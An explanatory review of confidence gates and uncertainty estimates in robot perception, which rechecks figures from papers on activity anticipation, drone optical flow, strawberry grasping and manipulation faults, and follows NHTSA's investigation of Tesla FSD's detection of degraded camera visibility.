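The near-equivalence holds for scores from similar networks and may not extend to other ways of computing confidence. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a commercial vision-language model five times what a person in a kitchen video would do next, then combined the ranked answers in three ways. Fitting an overall ranking to all the pairwise preferences gave the worst calibration for the top answer, yet it kept accuracy higher when a gate refused uncertain answers.

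### What a threshold costs

Changing the confidence threshold affects the error rate much more than changing the confidence score. On EGO4D, the error rate is 36.5% when every input is accepted and 19.9% when only the most confident 10% are. The robot's fallback must then handle the other 90%, so whether the stricter threshold is an improvement depends on how well the fallback performs on those inputs.

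The cost formula from the first section adds the cost of these deferrals to that of the accepted errors. If an error costs r times as much as a deferral, accepting everything costs 0.365r per input, measured in deferrals. Accepting 10% costs 0.199 × 0.10 × r + 0.90, or 0.0199r + 0.90. The two costs are equal when 0.345r = 0.90, or r ≈ 2.6, so accepting 10% has the lower cost when an error costs more than about 2.6 times as much as a deferral.

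But an engineer can also switch the robot's autonomy off, which costs exactly one deferral per input.

| Cost of an error, in deferrals | Accept everything | Accept 10% | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 7.30 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The 10% gate is the best of the three options only when an error is between 2.6 and 5 times as bad as a deferral, and even then it is only slightly better than never acting. Thresholds between 10% and 100% may do better at the lower end of that range. The gate helps so little because a fifth of the model's most confident decisions are still wrong. If a wrong move could injure somebody, an error is surely more than five times as bad as a deferral, and this gate would be worse than never acting.

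Gaus and colleagues searched for the best threshold at cost ratios from 0.5 to 20. At the low end, accepting everything was best. At 20, the best threshold was 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1, which defers most inputs. This threshold can do better than never acting only if fewer than 5% of the decisions it accepts are wrong. The error rate among the most confident 10% of decisions is much higher than that.

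The 5% comes from Chow's rule, the classic result on when a classifier should refuse. A prediction is worth accepting if its probability of being wrong is below the cost of refusing divided by the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability is unnecessary. If the limit is a 20% chance of error, the classifier accepts a label whether it is 88% or 96% likely to be right.

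An engineer can set the threshold by testing many values on labelled data, as Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) did in *When to Act*, or by calculating it from how bad each kind of error is. The calculation works only if confidence matches accuracy, so that 80% of labels given 80% confidence are right. They argue this for an assistive device that supports people with tremor or ataxia. Their model predicts which of 21 actions the user will begin next and is right 40% of the time. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 40 percentage points, which a correction fitted on validation data reduced to 4.

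With the threshold at 0.5, calibration raised the share of correct actions among those accepted from 62% to 80%. (The paper calls this a 47% relative improvement, but it is 29%.) The calibrated gate also accepted fewer than half as many inputs, because calibration had lowered the inflated scores. Much of the gain therefore comes from acting less often, and an engineer could have achieved that part by raising the threshold on the uncalibrated scores. Calibration does bring a score of 0.5 closer to a 50% chance of being correct, which helps an engineer choose an acceptance rate. This is compatible with the later paper, which plays down calibration, because how good a gate can be at a given acceptance rate depends on how well the scores rank the inputs.

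### Corrupted recordings and an impossible error rate

A system may be used in different conditions from those in which the engineer set the threshold. Gaus and colleagues simulated this by removing 10 to 50% of the frames in each recording, shuffling 10 to 50% of the pairs of frames, or adding random noise. This usefully extends the tests on object detectors in snow and fog, which did not include corrupted timing.

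On EGO4D, accuracy was still about 60.8% with half the frames missing. Average uncertainty rose only from 0.803 to 0.813, and its correlation with errors stayed at 0.30. Noise and shuffling changed the uncertainty by less than 0.8%. Gaus and colleagues conclude that the model reacts more to disrupted temporal structure than to low-level disturbances, but shuffling frames also disrupts temporal structure, and it had little effect.

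They also report that gating reduced the "execution error" under frame removal from 38.8% to 11.5%, with a threshold that accepts 80% of undamaged recordings. That would be surprising, since a stricter threshold, which accepts only the most confident 10% of undamaged recordings, gave 19.9%. The result is also inconsistent with a simple count. Of 1,000 damaged recordings, the model gets 388 wrong. If the gate refuses 200 and all of them are wrong, 188 errors remain among the 800 it accepts. That is an error rate of 23.5%, the lowest any ranking could achieve with 200 refusals.

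A different definition of the error rate doesn't explain the 11.5% at 80% acceptance either. The usual error rate, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls selective risk, counts errors among accepted predictions only. The 19.9% must follow this definition, because a gate that accepts 10% of inputs can't make errors on 19.9% of all inputs. If the 11.5% instead counted accepted errors as a share of all inputs, the 188 remaining errors would still make it 18.8%.

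The gate must therefore have accepted far fewer than 80% of the damaged recordings, or the figure is wrong. The published threshold of 0.476 supports the first explanation. If 80% of scores lie below it and none exceeds 1, their average can be at most 0.58. The reported average is 0.803, so the two numbers can't be on the same scale. Gaus and colleagues say they normalised entropy to run from 0 to 1 "when needed". If they set the threshold on normalised scores and applied it to raw ones, the gate would have rejected many more inputs than intended. This is a guess, and only the raw counts could settle it. With a correlation of 0.30 and a risk of error that rises steadily with uncertainty, accepting 80% of the damaged recordings should give an error rate of about 34%, a modest improvement on 38.8%.

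GTEA has the opposite problem. Its error under frame removal was 56.0% with and without the gate. Gaus and colleagues attribute this to the model being near the limit of its competence, but 46% is well above the 33% they found for GTEA, and the correlation was still 0.278. By the same estimate, refusing a fifth of the inputs should have reduced the error to about 51%. The assistive model of Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle was less accurate, at 40%, and benefited greatly from its gate, though it also smoothed its predictions over time. On iAssist, the reported fall from 3.47% to 0.10% is at least possible, because the gate can refuse more inputs than the model gets wrong.

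### Activities the model has never seen

Corruption leaves the correct activity on the model's list, but a person may also do something that isn't on it. Every label is then wrong, so the gate should always refuse. Gaus and colleagues tested this by leaving a random 20% of the activities out of training and measuring how well uncertainty separated them from the known ones. An AUROC of 1 would mean that uncertainty was always higher for the left-out activities, and 0.5 is chance.

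| Dataset | AUROC for unknown activities |
|---|---|
| EGO4D | 0.35 |
| GTEA | 0.42 |
| iAssist | 0.49 |

Gaus and colleagues describe this as near chance, but that overstates the result on EGO4D. The model was more confident about unknown activities than known ones there, with an average top probability of 73.8% compared with 66.3%, so a gate would have accepted the unknown activities more readily. This is probably because an unknown activity often resembles a known one in its movements and surroundings, so the model confidently assigns it the nearest label. Removing the rarest activities instead gave an AUROC of 0.67 on EGO4D, perhaps because they looked less like the others. With only seven activities, 20% is one or two, so the results must depend heavily on which ones were removed.

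Changing the threshold cannot fix a score that ranks unknown inputs as safer than known ones. Gaus and colleagues recommend a separate mechanism for detecting novel inputs, and a conservative fallback wherever new activities are likely. The density check that Beemelmanns and colleagues added to their object detector could serve as that mechanism if it has its own threshold.

### A simulated robot and its fallback

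To see how accepted errors might affect a robot, Gaus and colleagues connected the EGO4D model to a simulated robot that had to get through a narrow passage by going left, straight or right. As they let the robot act on its own more often, the collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. When they fixed the share of autonomous decisions at about 40%, four of the uncertainty scores led to nearly the same collision rate.

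The simulator is highly stylised. It numbers the seven activities from 0 to 6 and picks a direction from the remainder after dividing by three, so activities 0, 3 and 6 all mean left. The numbering has nothing to do with driving, yet it makes mistaking activity 0 for activity 3 harmless, while mistaking it for activity 1 can cause a crash. Waiting, the normal fallback, is safe by design, so more autonomy was almost bound to bring more collisions. The experiment translates classification errors into crashes, and Gaus and colleagues don't offer it as an estimate of risk for a real robot.

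Cost and collisions rose substantially when driving straight ahead replaced waiting as the fallback. Fallbacks differ just as much between real devices. When its gate blocks an action, the assistive device in *When to Act* follows the user's movement without adding force, which does little harm. A drone lining up with a moving vehicle has no such neutral option.

*Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems* (Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the fallback. Its model estimates a drone's heading relative to a ground vehicle from the vehicle's position and size in the camera image. The gate accepts an estimate if the vehicle looks large enough and the last few estimates agree; it doesn't use a σ. Otherwise, the drone either repeats its last command (freeze) or moves the command part of the way towards the new estimate (blend). The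 researchers tested both versions on indoor recordings with true headings from a motion-capture system, then added noise to the vehicle's apparent size or position. The table gives average errors in degrees.

| Condition | Acceptance rate | Error of accepted estimates | Command error, no gate | Command error, freeze | Command error, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 0.089 | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
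| Noisy size | 54% | 0.166 | 0.228 | 0.350 | 0.248 |
| Noisy position | 1.6% | 0.440 | 0.748 | 3.215 | 0.496 |

In every condition, the accepted estimates were better than average, so the gate worked by the usual measure. But with freezing, the commands that the drone would have followed were always worse than with no gate, and more than four times worse under strong position noise, because the drone kept repeating an old command while the vehicle moved on. Blending improved the commands under position noise but made them worse in the other two conditions.

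The gate may have contributed little even to the one success. When the gate rejects 98% of estimates, blending amounts to averaging over time, which reduces random noise by itself. Ahmari and colleagues did not test constant blending without a gate. They also used recordings, so a bad command never changed what the camera recorded next.

Their results also show a weakness in the cost formula, which assigns the same cost to every deferral. Repeating a command for one frame does almost no harm, but after a hundred frames the command may steer the robot the wrong way. For a moving robot, the cost of deferring grows with the time since the gate last accepted a reading, and a threshold chosen with a fixed cost will make the gate reject too many readings in bad conditions.

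## Drones, grippers and controllers that act on uncertainty

The gates described so far treat high uncertainty as a reason to distrust a reading, but high uncertainty can also carry information about the scene. In *Ajna*, Sanket, Singh and colleagues (2023) flew a small drone with a network that estimates optical flow (how far each point in the image moves between frames). The drone steered using the network's predicted uncertainty about the flow instead of the flow itself.

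### Ajna: steering by uncertainty

For each pixel, the network outputs the horizontal and vertical flow and an uncertainty for each. It learns from image pairs with known flow. Leaving out a tiny constant, the loss for one value is

e/u + u,

where e is the absolute flow error and u is the uncertainty, which a formula keeps positive. Setting the derivative, 1 − e/u², to zero gives u = √e, so for pixels that the network cannot distinguish, the best u is the square root of their average error. An average error of 4 pixels gives a u of 2, and an error of 16 pixels gives a u of 4. This u can rank pixels, but a developer would have to square it before comparing it with a limit in pixels. Sanket and colleagues require only that the uncertainty correlates with the error, and write that it may be qualitative.

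Flow errors are largest at the edges of nearby objects. Suppose a drone moves 10 cm sideways and its camera has a focal length of 300 pixels. A pole 1 m away shifts by 300 × 0.1/1 = 30 pixels, while the wall behind it, 5 m away, shifts by only 6. A strip of wall 24 pixels wide therefore disappears behind the pole on one side, and another strip appears on the opposite side. The pixels in these strips have no match in the other image, so the network learns to predict high uncertainty there. The camera is working properly, and a gate that discarded these pixels would discard the best evidence of an obstacle.

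Blinking lights, motion blur and surfaces with little texture also raise the uncertainty. In tests with over 7,000 images and 100 textures, however, the uncertainty was almost always far higher at depth edges than on surfaces with little texture. Sanket and colleagues then tested the drone on several tasks.

| Task | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging a ball, toy car, toy plane or another drone | 60 | 83.3% dodged |
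| Flying between upright cylinders | 50 | 86% successful |
| Flying between boxes | 50 | 82% successful |
| Flying through a simulated forest | 100 | 92% without collision |
| Finding a gap in a wall | 100 | 91% detected |

The objects in the first task came from about 5 or 6 m away at up to 8 m/s, which left the drone roughly a second to react. The figure for gaps measures how often the program outlined the gap well enough, not how often the drone flew through it. In another task, which was to find piles of objects on a surface, the uncertainty showed roughly where the pile was but rarely its outline.

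Ajna's main advantage is that it needs little computation. In the simulated forest, a network that estimates depth from single images succeeded in 97% of trials, but it was over 100 times as large as Ajna and took 12 times as long per image. A method that used a stereo camera succeeded in 99%. The drone never got through using a map of predicted occlusions (places where one object hides another), because the map marked the edges of the trees but not which side the trunk was on. Ajna's uncertainty is also higher on close objects, which move and blur more in the image.

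The right response to high uncertainty depends on the task. In the forest, high uncertainty marks a trunk to avoid. When the drone looks for a gap, uncertainty is higher inside the opening, where the background keeps appearing and disappearing behind the edges, so the drone flies towards the opening. Sanket and colleagues leave open how a drone would tell which case it is in.

They also argue that such a system may raise false alarms but should in principle never miss a moving object, since every moving object causes high uncertainty. In their detection test, the program found 89.2% of moving objects. Some of the misses may have been detections with poor outlines, because a detection counted only if it overlapped the object enough. The argument also depends on the network being unable to work out the motion of hidden points. A better flow network might infer that motion from the surroundings,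 which would make its uncertainty a weaker sign of an obstacle.

### UNCLE-Grasp: when to leave a strawberry

A fruit-picking robot can leave a doubtful strawberry on the plant and come back later, so deferring costs it less than it costs a drone in flight. *UNCLE-Grasp* (Mansour, Abouzeid and colleagues, 2026) makes this decision for strawberries behind leaves. The robot sees only part of the fruit, and a grasp that suits one guess about the hidden part may fail on another. The system works as follows:

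1. A depth camera measures the visible surface, and a neural network fills in the rest. The program runs the network 20 times with dropout, which gives 20 slightly different shapes.
2. It measures how much the position of each point varies across the 20 shapes. If the average variation is above a threshold, the robot leaves the strawberry.
3. For each shape, a second network proposes 200 grasps. The program discards those that would close on uncertain parts of the fruit, hit it with the gripper's jaws or approach it from a bad angle.
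4. It combines the forces that the remaining grasps could apply and calculates a score, ε, for the smallest push or twist that would bring the grip to its limit. If no grasp remains, ε is 0.
5. It calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of the 20 scores. The robot attempts a grasp only if m − zs is above 0, where z rises from 0.75 for an uncovered strawberry to 1.28 for the most heavily covered ones.

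The uncertainty here comes from disagreement between repeated predictions, a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. The network has no output that estimates noise in the camera's measurements. If all 20 runs make the same wrong prediction, they show no disagreement, so the method gives no warning.

The test in step 5 can let the robot reach for an uncovered strawberry even when most of the predicted shapes have no usable grasp. Suppose that every shape with a usable grasp has the same score and the others have a score of 0. With z = 1.28, the strawberry passes if at least 13 of the 20 shapes have a usable grasp, but with z = 0.75 it passes with at least 8. The test also doesn't measure how strong the grip is, because multiplying all 20 scores by the same number doesn't change the decision. And ε can be positive even if no single grasp would hold the fruit, because step 4 pools all the remaining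 grasps.

Mansour and colleagues tested the system on a robot arm, using 20 plastic strawberries for each of six conditions. In the first five, they left the fruit uncovered or deleted part of the camera's data to imitate leaves. In the sixth, real leaves covered about 70% of each strawberry. They compared the system with two simpler ones that predict the shape only once. One of these also checks the angle and clearance of each grasp. The table converts the published rates into numbers of strawberries.

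| System | No leaves or imitation leaves: attempted (of 100) | Picked | Failed | Real leaves: attempted (of 20) | Picked | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shape | 80 | 49 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One shape, with checks | 70 | 41 | 29 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| UNCLE-Grasp | 38 | 35 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

In the first five conditions, the gate worked very well. Compared with the simplest system, UNCLE-Grasp had 28 fewer failed grasps and picked 14 fewer strawberries, which is a good trade if a failed grasp costs more than half as much as an unpicked strawberry. (Some of the strawberries it did not attempt were ones that the detector had missed, so not all 62 were deliberate refusals.)

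With real leaves, UNCLE-Grasp attempted more strawberries than either simpler system and failed on two thirds of them. Mansour and colleagues nevertheless report an improvement, with a success rate per attempt of 0.517, compared with 0.367 for the system with checks. They averaged the success rates of five trials, so a trial with one attempt counts as much as a trial with four. Counting every attempt equally gives 4 successes in 12 for UNCLE-Grasp and 4 in 9 for the system with checks. There were too few attempts to show whether the gate helped or did harm. Imitation leaves only remove data, whereas real leaves may also distort the measurements around the fruit, which could explain why the results differed between the two.

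The abstract's main comparison also needs a correction. With imitation leaves covering about 87% of the fruit, the abstract gives a success rate per attempt of 0.800 for UNCLE-Grasp and 0.483 for the "strongest" alternative, but the simplest system scored 0.600. UNCLE-Grasp picked 4 of the 5 strawberries it attempted in this condition, and the simplest system picked 11 of 19.

Simulated trials showed that repeated predictions can agree even when most of the strawberry is hidden. UNCLE-Grasp attempted 30% of strawberries when leaves covered 29% of the surface, but 86% when they covered 87%. Mansour and colleagues explain that when so little is visible, the network predicts a typical strawberry shape, which is easy to grasp. This guess worked well in the simulation, where the robot picked 37 of 50 strawberries, compared with 34 for the best alternative. An oddly shaped strawberry behind the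 same leaves might produce the same agreement among the 20 predictions and the same decision to grasp.

The repeated predictions are also slow. UNCLE-Grasp computes for about 58 seconds per strawberry, compared with 2.5 seconds for the simplest system and 12 seconds for the system with checks.

### TRIAGE: one response for each kind of fault

If a robot arm lifts a cube and something seems wrong, the right response depends on the cause. Averaging several readings helps against noisy sensors but not against a cube that is heavier than expected. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, therefore adds two signals to an existing controller:

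- The noise signal measures how far the current readings are from those in normal operation, taking into account how the readings usually vary together. If it is above a threshold, the program replaces the readings with an average of five new ones.
- The dynamics signal compares the latest change in the readings with the change that five networks predicted from the previous readings and the robot's action. If it is above its own threshold, the program makes the next action 30% smaller.

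Kumar and colleagues call the noise signal aleatoric and the dynamics signal epistemic, but neither is a σ that a model assigns to its own output. The noise signal resembles the density check that Beemelmanns and colleagues used to find unfamiliar objects, and the dynamics signal resembles a Kalman filter's innovation.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation, attempting to lift a cube 1,000 times per condition. They added random noise to the sensors, doubled the cube's mass or did both. The combined controller in the table uses the same two signals but applies both responses whenever either signal is high.

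| Controller | No fault | Noisy sensors | Heavier cube | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100.0% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Always averages readings | 97.4% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Always reduces actions | 88.6% | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Combined | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| Separate responses | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

Responding to each fault separately raised the success rate 21 percentage points above the combined controller's when both faults occurred. With a heavier cube, the combined controller did slightly worse than the unchanged one, because averaging was the wrong response here and introduced errors into accurate readings.

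The method works only if sensor noise does not trigger the dynamics signal. Kumar and colleagues trained the five networks on both clean and noisy readings, always using the clean change as the target, to teach them to ignore noise. The table shows how often each signal crossed its threshold.

| Fault | Noise signal | Dynamics signal |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 85.2% of steps | 1.8% |
| Heavier cube | 6.1% | 12.4% |
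| Both | 84.6% | 13.8% |

If noise and extra weight trigger the dynamics signal independently, the two faults together should trigger it on 1 − (1 − 0.018) × (1 − 0.124) = 14.0% of steps. The actual rate was 13.8%, so noise neither hid the heavier cube nor caused many extra alarms. But these rates don't show whether the two signals tended to rise at the same moments, because both could have been high together on anywhere from 0 to 13.8% of steps. If the signals were independent, the overlap would be 11.7%.

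Kumar and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.048 between the signals, but they measured it on 21,324 pedestrian detections in video, not on the robot arm. Even on the arm, a low correlation would be weak evidence. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reduced the usual correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates by training separate parts of a model for each. However, *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) points out that if the true uncertainties are correlated, good estimates of them must be correlated too. The true uncertainties might be correlated on a real arm, since one collision could both damage a sensor and bend the gripper.

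The simulator may also contribute to the separation. Training makes the networks' predictions less sensitive to noise, but the program calculates the actual change from two readings that may be noisy. The dynamics signal's rate under noise is therefore probably low either because the threshold is well above the noise or because averaging had already cleaned the readings. That averaging was unrealistically good because it drew five new readings from the simulator's exact state at a single instant. A real robot would have to filter its readings or average them over time, so its success rates would probably be lower.

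The tests used random sensor noise, but a constant offset could cause the wrong response. Suppose a knock to the camera makes the cube appear 3 cm too far to the left. The readings still look normal, so the noise signal stays low. The gripper then closes beside the cube, which doesn't rise as predicted. If this triggers the dynamics signal, the arm will make smaller movements towards the wrong place.

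A threshold set from recorded data can also fail once the controller is running. When Kumar and colleagues set the threshold for the dynamics signal this way, it triggered on more than 98% of steps in normal operation, because prediction errors were five to ten times larger than in the recorded data. Resetting the threshold after a normal run of 300 steps reduced this to below 1%.

### Confidence and hazard

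A robot can also act on uncertainty by keeping a wider margin around obstacles that its perception model is less sure about. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, September 2026) includes data that show how this can go wrong. In the system it describes, a four-legged robot with a camera shares what it detects with a robot car that has no camera. Before either robot moves, a program calculates where that robot could be during the next 1.5 seconds. The program blocks the movement if the robot could enter the margin around an obstacle, leave the floor area identified as safe or meet the other robot.

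The vision model gives each detected object a confidence between 0 and 1. The table shows the 973 detections that the program used in a laboratory test.

| Object | Detections | Average confidence | Average distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 456 | 0.870 | 0.91 m | 0.51 m |
| Chair | 404 | 0.842 | 3.19 m | 0.99 m |
| Cabinet | 113 | 0.613 | 1.00 m | 0.64 m |

People were the closest objects on average and the ones a robot most needs to avoid, but they had the highest confidence. If the margin were 1 m multiplied by one minus the confidence, it would be 13 cm for a person, 16 cm for a chair and 39 cm for a cabinet.

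Better calibration wouldn't solve this. The model may have been right to be more confident about people, but confidence in a label doesn't indicate how far away the object is or how bad a collision would be. A σ for the object's position would be a better basis for the margin, though the designer would still have to decide how much more clearance a person needs than a cabinet.

Dwedar and colleagues also compared confidence with a risk score that the system calculates for each frame. The lowest confidence in a frame had a correlation of 0.30 with the risk score, so higher confidence tended to go with higher risk. The distance to the nearest obstacle had a correlation of −0.61 with the score, but if the system calculates the score partly from distance, some of that correlation results from the calculation itself. The score also doesn't count collisions or near misses. The evidence is narrow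 because all the detections come from 65 seconds of video at 30 frames per second, in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

The system's margin is the sum of allowances for the robot's size, errors in its position, perception errors and delay, plus a reserve. The perception allowance combines confidence with an estimate of how accurately the program can place the object on the floor. Delay may matter more than confidence or placement accuracy. Dwedar and colleagues estimate that one complete decision takes about 1.2 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.7 m in that time, almost twice the average distance at which the robot detected people.

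Some hazards go undetected, so there is no confidence to base a margin on. For 12 seconds of the test, the camera faced a stairwell, and the program found no obstacle in the robot's way in any of the 361 frames. It blocked every forward movement only because the stairs lay outside the floor area identified as safe.

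## Tesla's detection of degraded camera visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. It relies only on cameras, and low sun, fog or dust can hide a car ahead from them. The software therefore has to detect when visibility is too poor and warn the driver in time to take over. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating since October 2024 whether it does.

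According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and developed a "degradation detection system", which it sent to new and existing cars as a software update. The system acts as a gate that lets FSD keep driving while the view seems good enough and otherwise falls back to the driver.

### What is publicly known about the method

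Public documents don't explain how the software detects poor visibility, and nothing in them indicates that it predicts a variance. The best clues are in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. In it, the agency asks for the detection logic and for the threshold on the "confidence value that triggers the alert". It also asks for the classification cutoff and the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses for each of two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

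These terms would suit a classifier that sorts camera views into clear and obscured. Such a classifier would be closer to the activity-recognition models than to a network that outputs a σ in metres. But a regulator's question is weak evidence of how the software works, and the same letter mentions both confidence scores and sensor monitoring as possible ways to identify an obstruction.

Tesla's answers are mostly confidential. Tesla argued in a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which covers data on eight incidents, that publication would reveal details of its software and harm it competitively. It had made a similar request for data on 22 incidents in December 2025. In the first phase of the investigation, it asked for confidentiality "in perpetuity". One of its responses has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*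 (2025).

A federal judge has since upheld some of this secrecy in a lawsuit the Washington Post brought for access to Tesla safety records. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge let NHTSA withhold crash narratives and the cars' hardware and software versions. The judge was not convinced that the agency could also withhold data on the conditions for which the system is designed. Without the narratives and versions, outsiders can't check which software was running in a given crash or what it did.

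### The investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in one of them, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian. That crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

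On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, calls this a required step before a recall. The table compares the two phases, using the definitions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) and in the July 2026 letter.

| | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
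|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
| Estimated vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 at the start, 9 at the end | The same 9, with 6 more incidents to analyse |
| Alleged defect | FSD fails to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility | The degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |
| FSD counts as engaged if it was active within | 30 s before the crash | 15 s before the crash |

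The first letter was about whether FSD can cope with fog and glare. The second narrows the alleged defect, concentrating on whether FSD detects when it can't. Both letters exclude conditions that the car can correct, for example with wipers or headlights.

NHTSA's table for the nine crashes lists one person killed and one injured. (FOX 13 Seattle mentions two injury crashes besides the fatal one, but the two injury incidents in NHTSA's table may include the fatal crash.) In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, again with missed detections or late alerts. In each of those additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

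Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" could mean only that an alert one second earlier would have reduced the speed of impact, not that it would have prevented the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update would apparently have made no difference to the other six. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it extended its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

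Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. This claim doesn't cover fog or dust. The change could also make the gate less reliable, because a cutoff chosen on the old images may be wrong for the new ones. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted its cutoffs when it introduced the change.

The July letter also requests all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reads the request as a challenge to the removal of radar. NHTSA says only that the document appears relevant to the design changes and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Radar isn't affected by sun glare and works much better than a camera in fog, so it can serve as a redundant sensor.

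Tesla's reply to the letter was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA moved the deadline for eight of the 24 requests to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Those eight include the requests about individual crashes, alert thresholds and false alarms. Answers about detection delays, classification counts and software logic were still due in August. Tesla had also received extra time in the first phase, when NHTSA (2024) gave it until 31 January 2025 to describe its warnings and alerts.

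In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the case as an engineering analysis. By mid-November there appeared to be no public version of Tesla's reply, no recall over the alleged defect and no decision to close the case.

### Missed and late detection

A camera facing the sun still delivers images, so the problem can resemble a silent fault. If glare hides a stopped car and the software doesn't detect the glare, the road ahead may look empty, and nothing triggers FSD to brake or warn the driver. A system that always detected the car ahead would have less need for the gate, but in the additional crashes that NHTSA found, FSD failed to detect both the car ahead and the degraded visibility.

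A stricter gate would catch more obstructions but also cause more false alarms and unnecessary braking. NHTSA wants to know what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false alarms, and whether those changes made the system miss more obstructions.

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The gate could detect as many obstructions as before, but a driver who was looking away would be less likely to notice the alert. Tesla has not made its reasons public. It may have made the change because frequent loud alerts annoyed drivers or taught them to ignore the warning, which would be a safety concern. NHTSA has asked for the studies behind the decision.

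Late detection is easy to overlook in ordinary accuracy scores. Suppose glare lasts 10 seconds and the software recognises it after 3. If Tesla scored each video frame separately, the software would classify 70% of the obscured frames correctly, and every such obstruction would count as detected. But at 30 m/s, the car would have travelled 90 m before the software recognised the glare. The July letter therefore requests data on delays as well as counts: the time from the start of an obstruction to its recognition, from recognition to the driver alert, and from the alert to FSD switching itself off.

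### A takeover at motorway speed

In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) towards a stationary vehicle. Glare blinds the camera when the vehicle is 150 m away, and FSD keeps driving at the same speed. The software takes 1 second to recognise the glare and another 0.5 seconds to issue an alert, during which the car covers 45 m. The driver then needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, which takes another 75 m and leaves 30 m between the car and the stationary vehicle.

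At a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, stopping from this speed takes

30²/(2 × 7) = 64 m.

The car therefore hits the vehicle at √(30² − 2 × 7 × 30) = 21.9 m/s, or 79 km/h. These delays are invented, because Tesla has not published its detection times or its data on drivers' reactions. The table shows how different delays change the outcome.

| Time until the alert | Driver's reaction time | Distance left when braking starts | Outcome |
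|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.5 s | 75 m | Stops 11 m short |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 60 m | Impact at 28 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 30 m | Impact at 79 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 0 m | Impact at 108 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 75 m | Stops 11 m short |

If the driver needs 2.5 seconds, the alert has to come within about 0.4 seconds of the glare to avoid a collision. A driver who is already watching the road may see the stationary vehicle and brake before any alert, so a gate that is too slow to help a distracted driver can still be adequate for an attentive one.

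Drivers' beliefs about FSD affect how attentive they are. In its July letter, NHTSA quotes 15 public messages and asks Tesla whether they match what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, answered a user's question about texting while driving with "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA also asks for any studies of how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene.

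A fallback that depends on the driver may fail if the driver is asleep. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car at a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. The crash illustrates the risk of relying on the driver, but it isn't evidence about the degradation detection system, because investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played any part.

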